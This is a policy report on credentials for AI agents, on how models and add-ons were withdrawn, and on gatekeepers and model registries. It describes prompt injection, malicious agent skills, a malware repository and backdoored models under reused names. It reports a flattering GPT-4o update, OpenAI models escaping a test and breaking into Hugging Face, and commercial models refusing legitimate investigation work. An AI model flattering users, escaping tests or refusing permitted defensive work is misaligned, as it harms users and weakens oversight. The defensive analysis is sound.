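*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. Two instances of the same model can behave differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked one. The deployer, the company that runs the agent, would issue the ID. It would contain identifiers for the system and the instance, with links to the system's documentation, its incident record, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

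Encryption protects an agent's ID from being altered on its way to a service, and a signature shows that the named deployer wrote it. The deployer can also cryptographically tie the ID to the agent's messages, so the service can tell whether the agent copied it from another agent. These measures don't ensure that the information in the ID is accurate. Chan and colleagues note, for example, that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's published documentation.

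If an agent malfunctions and floods discussion forums with spam, each forum can block it, but the agent can move on to the next one. If the forums all reported the same ID to the deployer, the deployer could find the agent and shut it down. The links between IDs would help when a scammer has one agent create many others to make phone calls, because investigators could trace those agents back to the original agent and its user.

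The scammer could avoid this by running the agents himself. Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service, modelled on Let's Encrypt, that would issue IDs to people who run their own agents, so that honest ones are not locked out. But a dishonest user who ran his own agent would, as its deployer, receive the complaints about it.

### Signing each request

Websites often recognise bots by the name they give or by their network address. Anyone can copy a name, and cloud customers often use addresses that belong to the cloud company, so an address may not show who runs the bot. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a replacement, Web Bot Auth, in which bots sign their requests.

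Suppose a travel company runs an agent that compares hotel prices. The company creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its website. When the agent requests a page from a hotel, it sends that address, the key's identifier, and start and expiry times, and signs them together with the name of the hotel's site. The hotel's server fetches the public key, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later visits. It can then admit, slow down or block the travel company's requests. The scheme needs no new certificate authority (CA), because the company's ordinary web certificate shows that the key came from its site.

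The minimum signature covers the hotel site's name but not the page requested, so anyone who intercepted one could reuse it for other requests to the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major therefore recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and suggest that cautious operators sign more of the request.

The scheme is weakest at withdrawing trust. If someone steals the travel company's key, the company can remove it from its website, but each hotel will accept the key until the hotel refreshes its copy, which takes up to a day in the draft's example. The draft defines no revocation mechanism. A hotel can also block a badly behaved operator's address, but the operator can set up another. Meunier and Major acknowledge this, and write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

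### Names, versions and a public log

Web Bot Auth helps a website recognise a visiting agent. The Agent Name Service (ANS) also helps one agent check another. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's payment agent that is told to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent and needs to know whether that agent really belongs to the supplier.

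To register the agent, the supplier sends its domain name, the agent's version number and a public key to a registration authority. The authority checks that the supplier controls the domain, much as a web CA would. The supplier then has two certificates, an ordinary one for the domain and one that ties the key to this version of the agent. The authority records the registration in an append-only log, and the supplier updates its domain's public records to point to the log entry.

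The payment agent can choose how much to check. At the lowest level, bronze, it checks only the ordinary web certificate. At silver, it also compares the certificate with a fingerprint stored in the domain's records, and at gold it checks the log as well. Gold would be sensible for a $50,000 payment.

Every change to the agent's software requires a new version number and a new registration. When the supplier retires an agent, or someone else takes over its domain, the authority revokes the registration and adds a revocation entry to the log. The draft's target is for the revocation to appear in the private CA's records in under five minutes.

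This protects the supplier's name better than it protects the customer. The log shows which version the supplier declared, but not which software is running. A supplier could pass a security audit, quietly change its model and not register the change. This is one of the dangers Courtney and colleagues want to address, but they leave proof of the running software to future work. A fraudster with a look-alike domain could also register it, since the minimum requirements do not include a company's legal identity. Adding a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for organisations, is optional.

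### Permissions and trust scores

A payment company may care more about an agent's spending limit than its name. In *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)*, Sharif (2026) proposes putting this limit in the agent's certificate, along with the tools the agent may use, the model it runs on and a trust score from 0 to 100. Both the first version, published in April, and the August revision include the trust score and make certificates expire after one hour by default.

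The agent creates a key pair and sends the public key, with evidence about its model and software, to a CA run by its own organisation. The CA checks the evidence, calculates the score, submits the certificate to a public log and attaches the log's signed timestamp. If the agent creates a sub-agent, the CA must not give the sub-agent wider permissions or a higher spending limit than its parent has. Revoking the parent's certificate also revokes those of all its descendants.

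The CA withdraws certificates mainly by letting them expire, as with the web's shortest-lived certificates. For emergencies, it publishes a new revocation list at least every minute and answers individual queries in under a second. Services must refuse agents when they can't reach the query service. Most browser makers rejected that rule for websites, and shops that depend on agents might object too.

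The spending limit is the most convincing part, because the payment company can enforce it whatever the agent does. The trust score is much weaker. A dishonest company that ran its own CA could award its agents 100, so other companies would still have to decide whose scores to believe. The score also falls when an agent is idle:

current score = last score − (points lost per hour × hours since the last update), with a minimum of 0.

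At the draft's typical rate of two points an hour, an agent that starts with 80 points reaches zero after 40 hours. An honest agent that nobody used over a long weekend would therefore lose all access unless its CA updated the score.

The model name in the certificate may also be false. Sharif calls a company's own statement about its model "trivially falsifiable" and recommends that CAs check it with model fingerprints or hardware attestation. Both methods have the limits described in the previous two sections.

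### A domain for agents

The Agent Community Foundation wants to run a new internet domain, .agent, whose registrants would have to meet rules on transparency and liability. ICANN, which oversees domain names, already has some restricted domains, such as .edu. Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair and an unpaid adviser to the foundation, said the foundation hoped to qualify for a process that gives community groups priority and avoids an auction. She named Vercel and Unstoppable Domains as possible rival bidders.

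Applications were due on 12 August 2026, and Dyson expected a decision in 2027. She put the cost of applying at $500,000 or more. Dyson herself proposes requiring liability insurance for every registered agent, because an insurer with money at risk would have a reason to check the operator.

A registry of this kind could presumably take a name away from an operator who broke its rules. But the operator could move the agent to a .com address, so losing the name would matter only if services required a .agent address.

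### Drafts, standards and live systems

None of these designs is an adopted standard. Three of them are drafts published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a draft. The IETF does not endorse such drafts and they have no formal standing, according to its notice on an earlier version of Web Bot Auth, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2026).

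Web Bot Auth has since progressed further than the others. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) became a working-group document on 1 September, its IETF page shows. That was four months after the group's deadline for finishing its main specifications, according to the guide *web-bot-auth*.

| Design | Who issues the credential | What it covers | How someone withdraws it | Status |
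|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDs for AI systems | The deployer | One running agent, its system and its incident record | The deployer shuts down the agent | Research proposal |
| Web Bot Auth | The bot's operator | The operator's web address and key | The operator removes the key; websites block the address | Working-group draft, in use |
| Agent Name Service | A registration authority and two CAs | A domain, a version and a key | The authority revokes it and logs the revocation | Individual draft, in use at GoDaddy |
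| Agent Public Key Infrastructure | The operator's own CA | Permissions, model, score and key | It expires, or the CA revokes it | Individual draft |
| .agent domain | The domain's registry | A name and an accountable owner | Rules not settled | Proposal to ICANN |

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, already verifies Web Bot Auth signatures. GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names, runs a live registry based on ANS. Its *ANS Developer Documentation* describes the same steps as above, with automatic domain checks for GoDaddy customers. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* lets users search for registered agents. Registered agents get a "verified" badge, according to TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names*. Users may well misread the badge, as they did the browser padlock.

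Companies also issue certificates for their own purposes. Sharif cites a March 2026 survey by HID, an identity company, in which 16% of enterprises said they already gave certificates to AI agents. The figure does not measure how many outside services would accept those certificates.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, it asked basic questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, such as what information an agent's identity should include and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that NIST received over 600 formal responses and plans a demonstration project. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, offers a summary of the responses on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites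 further comments with no fixed deadline.

NIST staff have also started a series of articles on agent identity. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and on 27 October Booth (2026) set out principles for building one in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Also in August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government had no unified system across agencies for identifying its own agents, as reported in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

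### Good credentials, bad behaviour

A valid credential is weak evidence of how an agent will behave. Meunier and Major write that a signature does not show whether a bot is harmless or even who operates it. Sharif excludes prompt injection, an attack in which, for instance, hidden text on a web page gives an agent new instructions. An honest company's agent could read such a page and start sending money to a thief while its certificate remained valid.

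Add-ons create a similar danger. OpenClaw is a popular agent that people run themselves and extend with "skills" written by strangers. Riley (2026), in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, reports that researchers found 12% to 20% of the skills in OpenClaw's repository and related repositories were intentionally harmful. A credential for the agent would identify the person who installed a harmful skill, and that person may be the skill's first victim. Riley therefore wants registries that check the software and list what people can trust.

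Certifying behaviour is harder than certifying names. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest certificates stating which tools an agent can use, how it handles sensitive data and how much it may do without human approval. They also warn about TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, perhaps because dubious sites had the most to gain from being certified.

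Supporters of agent credentials can reply that website certificates are useful even though they don't guarantee good behaviour either. If an agent goes wrong, the service can use its credential to find out whom to contact, and a spending limit can cap the loss. These measures work for operators with a reputation or assets to protect. Someone who can get a new domain for a few dollars has little to lose, which is the best argument for Dyson's insurance requirement.

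### Agents that pass as people

An agent can also skip the credential and use its owner's browser, where the owner is already logged in. The agent's clicks may then look like the owner's to the website. Meunier and Major stress that a website can learn nothing from an unsigned request, not even whether a person or a program sent it.

This matters less for blame than one might expect, because a bank already knows whose account the agent is using and can hold that customer responsible. But the bank doesn't know whether the customer approved a particular payment, and a web certificate for the agent wouldn't show that. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector*, reports that several groups are working on this gap between an agent's identity and its authority, including GLEIF, which runs the Legal Entity Identifier system, and FIDO, which develops login standards.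 Some proposed solutions involve asking a person to approve an action.

Websites could also reward honesty. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, with simpler pages and higher request limits. In January 2025 they expected demand for such channels because agents struggled with websites built for people, but warned that the advantage of simpler pages might not last. Agents have improved a lot since then, so higher limits are probably now the better incentive.

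A website could instead require an ID from every visitor that fails a test for being human. As agents get better at these tests, the website would have to make the tests stricter or require an ID from everyone, including people who have never used an agent.

### Anonymity and the power of issuers

If an agent had to show the same ID everywhere, websites could compare records and track its owner across the web, as they do with cookies. Chan and colleagues add that governments could force deployers to reveal their users, and that services might unfairly rank people by their agents' histories. These risks are a particular concern for whistleblowers.

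If most services required agents to have credentials from a handful of companies, those companies could cut an operator off from much of the web by rejecting it. Operators would need a choice of issuers, as website owners have with certificate authorities.

One compromise is to have an intermediary hold the owner's identity and reveal it only when necessary, for instance in a legal investigation. Car registration works roughly this way, since most people who see a number plate can't look up the driver. The intermediary would still know every owner's identity, and a thief or a government could obtain its records.

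*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system in which a bot's operator registers with an organisation called an anchor. The anchor checks that the operator meets a published policy, which might require it to be a real company or to pay $100, and then signs an endorsement. When the bot visits a new website, it shows that it holds a valid endorsement by using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing else. The website, or a service working for it, then issues an anonymous credential that allows a limited number of requests.

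The credential shows the website which anchor approved the bot but not which bot it is, and the website can't use it to link the bot's visits. Even an anchor that runs the website can't trace the credential to an operator. Each endorsement works only once per website in a given period, so a bot can't get around its limit by requesting another credential.

Anonymity makes withdrawal much harder. A website cannot block one bad bot by name or tell the anchor which of its customers misbehaved. It can only wait until the bot reaches its limit, or reject everyone that anchor has approved. If registration is cheap, one operator can also collect several endorsements. Rescorla and Barnes accept these drawbacks in exchange for privacy, and warn that their draft has not yet had much security analysis.

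Their system would still need gatekeepers. They would like there to be few anchors, or at least few policies, so that a bot needs only a few endorsements to visit most websites. The anchors could refuse to register a bot, though they could not track it across the web.

How much identification an agent should provide therefore depends on what it does. Chan and colleagues would require IDs only for actions such as making large payments and contacting people, and would let agents without IDs keep using other services, perhaps more slowly. An agent that only reads public pages could use an anonymous credential with a request limit, while a bank asked to send $50,000 would reasonably want a name.

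## What happened when AI models had to be withdrawn

A bank that blocks a misbehaving agent protects its own customers, but the model behind the agent stays in use elsewhere. Since 2023, developers and hubs have tried to withdraw several models and add-ons, and their success depended mostly on who held the copies.

### A ChatGPT update that lasted five days

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

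Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because a small user trial had gone well and none of its launch tests measured flattery. By Sunday, users' feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. Late that night, staff changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it first and paying users followed on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

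OpenAI didn't have to find or persuade anyone, because it held the only copy. But it had not announced the update beforehand. If it had logged a hash of the running model and offered attestation, customers could have seen both changes for themselves.

Withdrawing a hosted model can also affect too many people. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). American customers lost access even though the order did not restrict them. According to a policy paper from Aspen Digital, the order followed a report of a way around the models' safeguards, and the department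 lifted it on 30 June.

### Removing things from a hub

A hub can delete a page quickly once somebody identifies it as malicious. In May 2026 an account called Open-OSS published an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model on Hugging Face. The security company HiddenLayer describes the attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a small program. On Windows, that program downloaded software that stole passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

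The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated. 657 of the accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two auto-generated patterns. The number of real victims is unknown.

HiddenLayer published its first warning on the afternoon of 7 May, while the page was still up. By early the next morning, Hugging Face had removed the page. But on 24 April, another account had uploaded six repositories containing a nearly identical program. Deleting pages also didn't help people who had already run the program, and HiddenLayer told them to wipe their computers and replace every password stored there.

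Users' software would have stopped the attack if it had required OpenAI's signature. A log of file hashes would have helped less, because the program took its commands from a public text-sharing site and the attackers could change what it did without changing the repository.

Deleted accounts create a different danger, because Hugging Face identifies a model by its account and model name, and anyone can register a deleted account's name again. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still offered some models whose original accounts were gone. For each service, they registered an abandoned account name, uploaded a model with a backdoor under the old model's name, and gained control of the rented machine that ran it. They then removed the backdoors, and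 they report no criminal use of the method.

The switch is hardest to notice when a company has moved its models to a new account and deleted the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so customers' programs keep working. If a stranger then registers the old name, the same requests fetch the stranger's model without an error.

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now checks every day for models whose accounts have disappeared and blocks customers from deploying them. Like a browser rejecting a certificate, this protects customers without requiring them to do anything. But it covers only Google's service, and the researchers found thousands of public software projects that still referred to models a stranger could replace. Those projects' developers can protect users by specifying an exact version of each model, so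 that a replacement with the same name won't load.

The third hub case involved skills, the add-ons for the OpenClaw agent. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported that researchers had found more than 230 harmful skills between 27 January and 1 February. According to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, the attackers registered as developers on ClawHub, OpenClaw's official registry, and uploaded skills in bulk.

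The security company Koi audited the whole registry and found that 341 of its 2,857 skills were malicious, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824, according to an update to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026). The malicious share had fallen from 12% to under 8%, but the number of malicious skills had more than doubled.

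Koi gave ClawHub its list for removal, and ClawHub added automatic scanning. In a follow-up covering February to May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Another security company had exposed one of them in March, but it was still available in mid-May. Its author had added 22 megabytes of filler to a file, and many scanners skip files that large. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Some of the earliest malicious skills had set up a scheduled task that kept contacting the attackers after the user removed the skill.

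Koi also released Clawdex, a tool that checks the skills already on a user's computer against Koi's list of malicious ones. Deleting a skill from the registry doesn't warn people who already have it. Clawdex can, but only if they install it. They also have to tell it apart from fakes, because Koi found malicious skills posing as security scanners. Koi, HiddenLayer and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but they published details that others can check.

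### Weights that outlived their withdrawal

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model available only to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone on the message board 4chan shared the weights as a torrent. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

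Three days after the leak, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies, and it did. GitHub also complied with Meta's requests, but such requests could not stop people from sharing the torrent. In June, two US senators complained that LLaMA was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". Their letter, published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After 'Leak'* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), also mentions Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA. Alpaca went offline soon after its release because it gave false and troubling answers, but this did not affect other copies of LLaMA.

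Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator that Runway released in 2022. Its developers trained it on images from LAION-5B, a huge index of images on the web. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index contained links to images of child sexual abuse. The non-profit behind LAION-5B withdrew it immediately and released a cleaned version eight months later, after researchers had deleted more than 2,000 links. Models trained on the old version were still available when the cleaned one was released.

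Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, days after a researcher asked the company why it was still there. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. People had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than six million times in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Civitai, another model hub, kept the model and hundreds of derivatives, and said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

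Users soon posted copies on Hugging Face itself. One was an archival copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. Another was a mirror, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, with a note that Runway had no connection to it. The original address now returned only a "not found" error. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, took this for a licensing problem and asked for access. Another user recommended a repository "with the same content". Neither the error nor this reply explained why researchers had wanted the model withdrawn.

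After payment companies pressured Civitai into banning models used to make sexual images of real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

| Case | When the problem began | Who noticed | How long withdrawal took | What stayed in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update | 24 April 2025 | OpenAI's users and staff | Five days | Nothing that users could reach |
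| Fake OpenAI repository | By 24 April 2026, in related repositories | HiddenLayer | Under a day after discovery | Infected computers and stolen passwords |
| Abandoned account names | Unknown | Unit 42 | Google began blocking after a report in February 2025 | Thousands of projects naming such models |
| OpenClaw skills | By late January 2026 | Several security companies | From March to at least mid-May for one skill | Installed skills and scheduled tasks |
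| LLaMA | 3 March 2023 | Internet users | Three days to the first takedown request | Torrents and private copies |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | Stanford researchers | Eight months after their report | Mirrors, derivatives and private copies |

### Why nobody can revoke a model's weights

Browsers reject a revoked web certificate, even if a thief still has a copy. But a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion runs on the user's own computer without anyone else having to accept it, so it produces the same results whether Runway supports the model, disowns it or deletes its page.

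AISI says a developer's options to withdraw a model, monitor its use and control access are "lost permanently" once the weights are public. Publishing a safer version doesn't restore those options, because nobody has to install it.

This permanence is also a benefit of open-weight models. AISI notes that they give users a dependable base that the developer can't change or discontinue. A company that relied on Fable 5 in June 2026 lost it overnight because of a dispute it had no part in, while one running an open-weight model on its own computers could have carried on working.

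### What a developer can still withdraw

| What someone withdraws | Whom this reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted service | Everyone who uses the model through it | Anyone with a copy of the weights |
| A hub page | New users of that hub, and programs that fetch the model from it | Existing copies and other hubs |
| Updates and support | Users who need corrections or help | Users satisfied with the version they have |
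| Permission under a licence | Hubs and companies that a court can reach | Anonymous users, and anyone the licence already allows to share copies |
| A signature or other credential | Software and services that check it | Everyone whose software does not check |

Withdrawing permission partly worked for Meta because LLaMA's licence had never allowed the public to share the model. Runway was in a weaker position because Stable Diffusion's licence allows people to share copies, and the mirrors carry the same licence.

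These measures work best on businesses that want to obey the law and avoid accidents. If a model for reading scans missed tumours, hospitals would want to stop using it, and deleting its page and clearly explaining why might be enough to get most of them to stop. But when a model is withdrawn because it will produce images of child abuse, the people who most need to be stopped will ignore the withdrawal.

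### Warning the people who built on a model

A public log could help with accidents by showing whom to warn. Each entry for a derivative model would contain the model's hash, its parent's hash and its maker's signature. When a developer recalled a model, a program would follow the parent hashes to find every logged model derived from it, directly or indirectly. Firms that run models could register the hashes of the models they use and receive warnings automatically.

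For the insurer's claims-handling agent, the search would lead from the large company's original model to the anonymous user's compressed version, and then to the software firm that had registered its use of that version. The firm could then warn the insurer. This would work even if the anonymous user answered no messages, as long as he had named the parent model when he published his version.

The register of firms should probably be private, because a public one would let attackers see which firms were running a faulty model. A national cyber security agency or the hub could hold it and send the warnings, but outsiders could not check whether every firm on it had received a warning.

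The list would have large gaps, since most models on Hugging Face name no parent and investigators can't trace distilled models through their weights. A search for matching hashes can miss even an exact conversion. For example, Hugging Face hosts a version of Stable Diffusion that someone converted for different software and checked against the source to confirm that the numbers matched. Investigators would find this version only through its declared parent.

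Attackers would avoid declaring any connection between their repositories. HiddenLayer found the six older repositories because some of the suspicious accounts that had liked the fake OpenAI repository also followed the account that owned them. The program in the older repositories had a different hash from the one in the fake repository, and nothing in the files' declared history would have linked them, so an investigator had to notice the connection between the accounts.

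Some people would also ignore a warning, just as most website owners didn't revoke their certificates after Heartbleed. The log would still help developers reach careful users. Runway could have logged its reason for withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5, and software that checked the log could have shown that reason to people like aki0327.

### Using the months before open models catch up

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, but defenders can try to make it less dangerous before it is released. Open-weight models lagged behind hosted models by four to seven months in hacking, and AISI calls this lag a "preparation time". During that time, defenders could use the best hosted models to find and fix flaws in important software. Once a flaw is fixed, no copy of a model can exploit it, including untraceable copies that a recall would miss.

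Anthropic's Project Glasswing has tried this since April 2026 by giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. By 22 May, the companies taking part had found more than ten thousand flaws in their own software. Aspen Digital also gives Anthropic's figures for a search of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,587 |
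| Reported to the software's maintainers | About 530 |
| Fixed by 22 May 2026 | 75 |

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. At the rate of the first six or seven weeks, fixing all 1,587 flaws would take more than two years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the count came early and repairs may have sped up. Anthropic had not published the underlying data.

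Other evidence is mixed. The median time to fix a flaw on the US government's list of those already under attack had risen from 32 to 43 days. That is well within four months, but half of the flaws take longer than 43 days. Owners patched most servers vulnerable to Heartbleed within three weeks, but that was one famous flaw, and thousands of obscure flaws at once are much harder to deal with. Attackers also learn from public warnings, and on average they now exploit a flaw less than a day after its disclosure.

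A leak like LLaMA's would end the preparation time immediately. Even without one, that time may be shorter than the lag between models suggests. Aspen Digital reports that Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos's findings with older Anthropic models, including Opus 4.6, by adding software that gave them tools and memory. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, so an attacker might already be able to do something similar with an open-weight model.

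Defenders can use the time only if they have suitable models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate because its requests resembled hacking, so its staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Aspen Digital argues that governments should concentrate less on restricting models and give operators of essential services more access to AI tools, with training and help in checking the results. This seems right for software flaws, which are already easier to find than to fix.

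More time would not help with some harms. With enough time, a software company can repair a flaw before criminals find it, but no patch protects a child from someone who uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make an abusive image of her.

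## Who could act as gatekeeper, and what the law now requires

To protect that child, somebody would have to stop the model from running. Browsers do something similar when they refuse a bad certificate, but their users cooperate.

### Whom the check protects

A bank's customer controls her own computer, and she could lose her savings if her browser accepted a false certificate. She therefore has no reason to turn off the browser's certificate check, and she installs the updates that keep it working.

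The person misusing a model controls the computer it runs on, while other people are at risk. If a fraudster tried to write scam messages with a derivative model and his software refused to load it, he would switch to other software or delete the check from an open-source program. Film studios have the same trouble with copy protection, which has to work on machines whose owners don't want it.

The argument applies much less to accidents and to attacks on the user. The people who downloaded the fake OpenAI repository would have been glad if their program had refused the file, and a hospital would want the same protection from a tampered model. A fraudster may also check signatures to keep his own passwords from being stolen, but that doesn't protect his victims.

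Careless firms fall in between. If a developer recalls a model that gives bad medical advice, a small company using it may not object to the recall, but replacing the model costs money, and the bad advice mostly harms the company's customers. A check that is on by default would probably work for such firms, because turning it off takes effort and would look bad in court.

A removable check might also stop some misusers who lack the skill or patience to remove it. It is hard to estimate how many, and the check would stop fewer once somebody published a version of the program without it.

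### Testing the candidates

A gatekeeper for models would need to see which model someone is using, be able to refuse it, be hard to avoid, and have a reason to act. None of the candidates meets all four conditions when the problem is misuse.

| Candidate | Sees the model in use? | Can refuse it? | How to avoid it | Reason to act without a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | No, only uploads and downloads | Yes, by removing the page | Another hub, a torrent or a disk | Reputation, pressure from business partners |
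| Inference provider | Yes | Yes | Rent a bare machine or buy one | Reputation, fear of lawsuits |
| Cloud company renting out machines | Rarely | Yes, by closing the account | Another cloud company, or own hardware | Weak, since the customer is paying |
| Operating system or program that runs models | Yes | Until the owner removes the check | A modified program | Strong for tampered files, weak for misuse |
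| Chip maker | No | Mainly by refusing to sell | Resellers, or rented servers abroad | Weak |
| Large buyer | Yes, in its own systems | Yes | Sell to somebody else | Strong |
| Insurer | Only what the customer discloses | It can refuse cover | Go without insurance | Strong for losses it would pay |

Hubs are a convenient place to check files because so many downloads go through Hugging Face, but they can't control a file once someone has downloaded it. Uploaders can also move elsewhere, as they did when payment companies pressured Civitai into banning models of real people. That episode suggests payment companies can act as gatekeepers too, though only over hubs that need to take payments.

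An inference provider sells access to models that it runs on its own machines, so it knows which models it offers and can watch for abuse. It has the most power over the largest models, because few people own hardware that can run them. This power will shrink as small models improve.

A customer who rents a bare machine can load any model onto it. The cloud company could identify the model only by inspecting the customer's files or memory, and customers such as hospitals and banks pay for a service that keeps those private. The company does know who is paying. The US Commerce Department once proposed making cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report certain large training runs, but the rules never took effect. They would have done little to prevent misuse of a finished model, since running one takes far less computing power than training it.

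Governments may also be unable to compel the relevant cloud company to act. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of giving the weights away and selling the services around them. Customers of those services would depend on a Chinese company, which might ignore an American recall.

The closest equivalent to a browser is the program that loads the model, or the operating system underneath it. Either could check the publisher's signature and a list of recalled models before running the model. On a laptop or a server, though, the owner can override the check, and changing one weight would get a model past a list of recalled hashes. The makers of these programs should still add the check and turn it on by default, since it would benefit most users.

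Chip makers attract regulators because there are few of them. For now, their main power is to refuse a sale. A processor does much the same multiplications for a medical model as for one that writes malicious software, so it is hard to block only the harmful model at the chip. Chip makers could design future chips to run only approved models, but this would give whoever approves the models power over every chip owner, and it wouldn't affect chips already sold.

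Large buyers and insurers have the best reasons to act, because they lose money when a model fails. A hospital can require suppliers by contract to use signed models, log their tests and name every model their product was built from. The insurer whose claims-handling agent leaked medical records could have demanded such a list and learned that one link in the chain was an anonymous user before giving the agent any records. A company that insured the software firm could have asked for the same list and charged more without it. But these measures don't constrain fraudsters, who have no procurement rules to follow and don't buy liability insurance.

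Honest use therefore has several plausible gatekeepers. For misuse, the best remaining ones are inference providers and the services a fraudster's agent has to deal with, such as banks. Inference providers can fill this role as long as the strongest models are too big for most people to run, and banks and other services can demand credentials from the agent.

### A registry that customers must check

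A law could give reluctant gatekeepers a reason to act. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that national governments keep a database of the most advanced models and require developers to register each one before deployment. Each entry would include the developer's identity, the model's size, test results and security measures, the computing power and data used to train it, and whether its weights are open. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year.

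The main penalty for not registering would be the loss of customers. Businesses would have to verify that any model covered by the scheme was registered, and would face fines if they used one that wasn't. McKernon and colleagues compare this duty to American rules that make pharmacies check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner, and employers check that a worker may legally work. Developers would also face fines, set as a percentage of turnover, as a secondary penalty.

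This is close to the power that browser makers have over certificate authorities (CAs). A registry law would ban businesses from using unregistered models, to try to make those models as worthless as a rejected certificate. McKernon and colleagues expect the rule to work best between businesses, and think that prosecuting every member of the public who uses a language model would waste public money. They would prefer to put the duty on the makers of phones, search engines and other software. The law would mostly not reach an individual running a model at home.

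Registration would not mean that a model was safe. McKernon and colleagues left out licences and mandatory standards because they thought the methods for testing safety were too immature. But they also proposed a visible stamp for registered models, similar to the browser padlock and at least as easy to misread.

Derivative models are the hardest part of registration. Developers could register similar models as a family and keep full details only for the most capable ones. Each registered model would have a public identifier, but if someone else compressed the weights, the new file would not include it. A company holding that file would have to work out whether it came from a model that needed registration. The registry could help by publishing file hashes and letting the makers of derivatives add their own. It would then be much like the public log of parent and child models described in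 the previous section.

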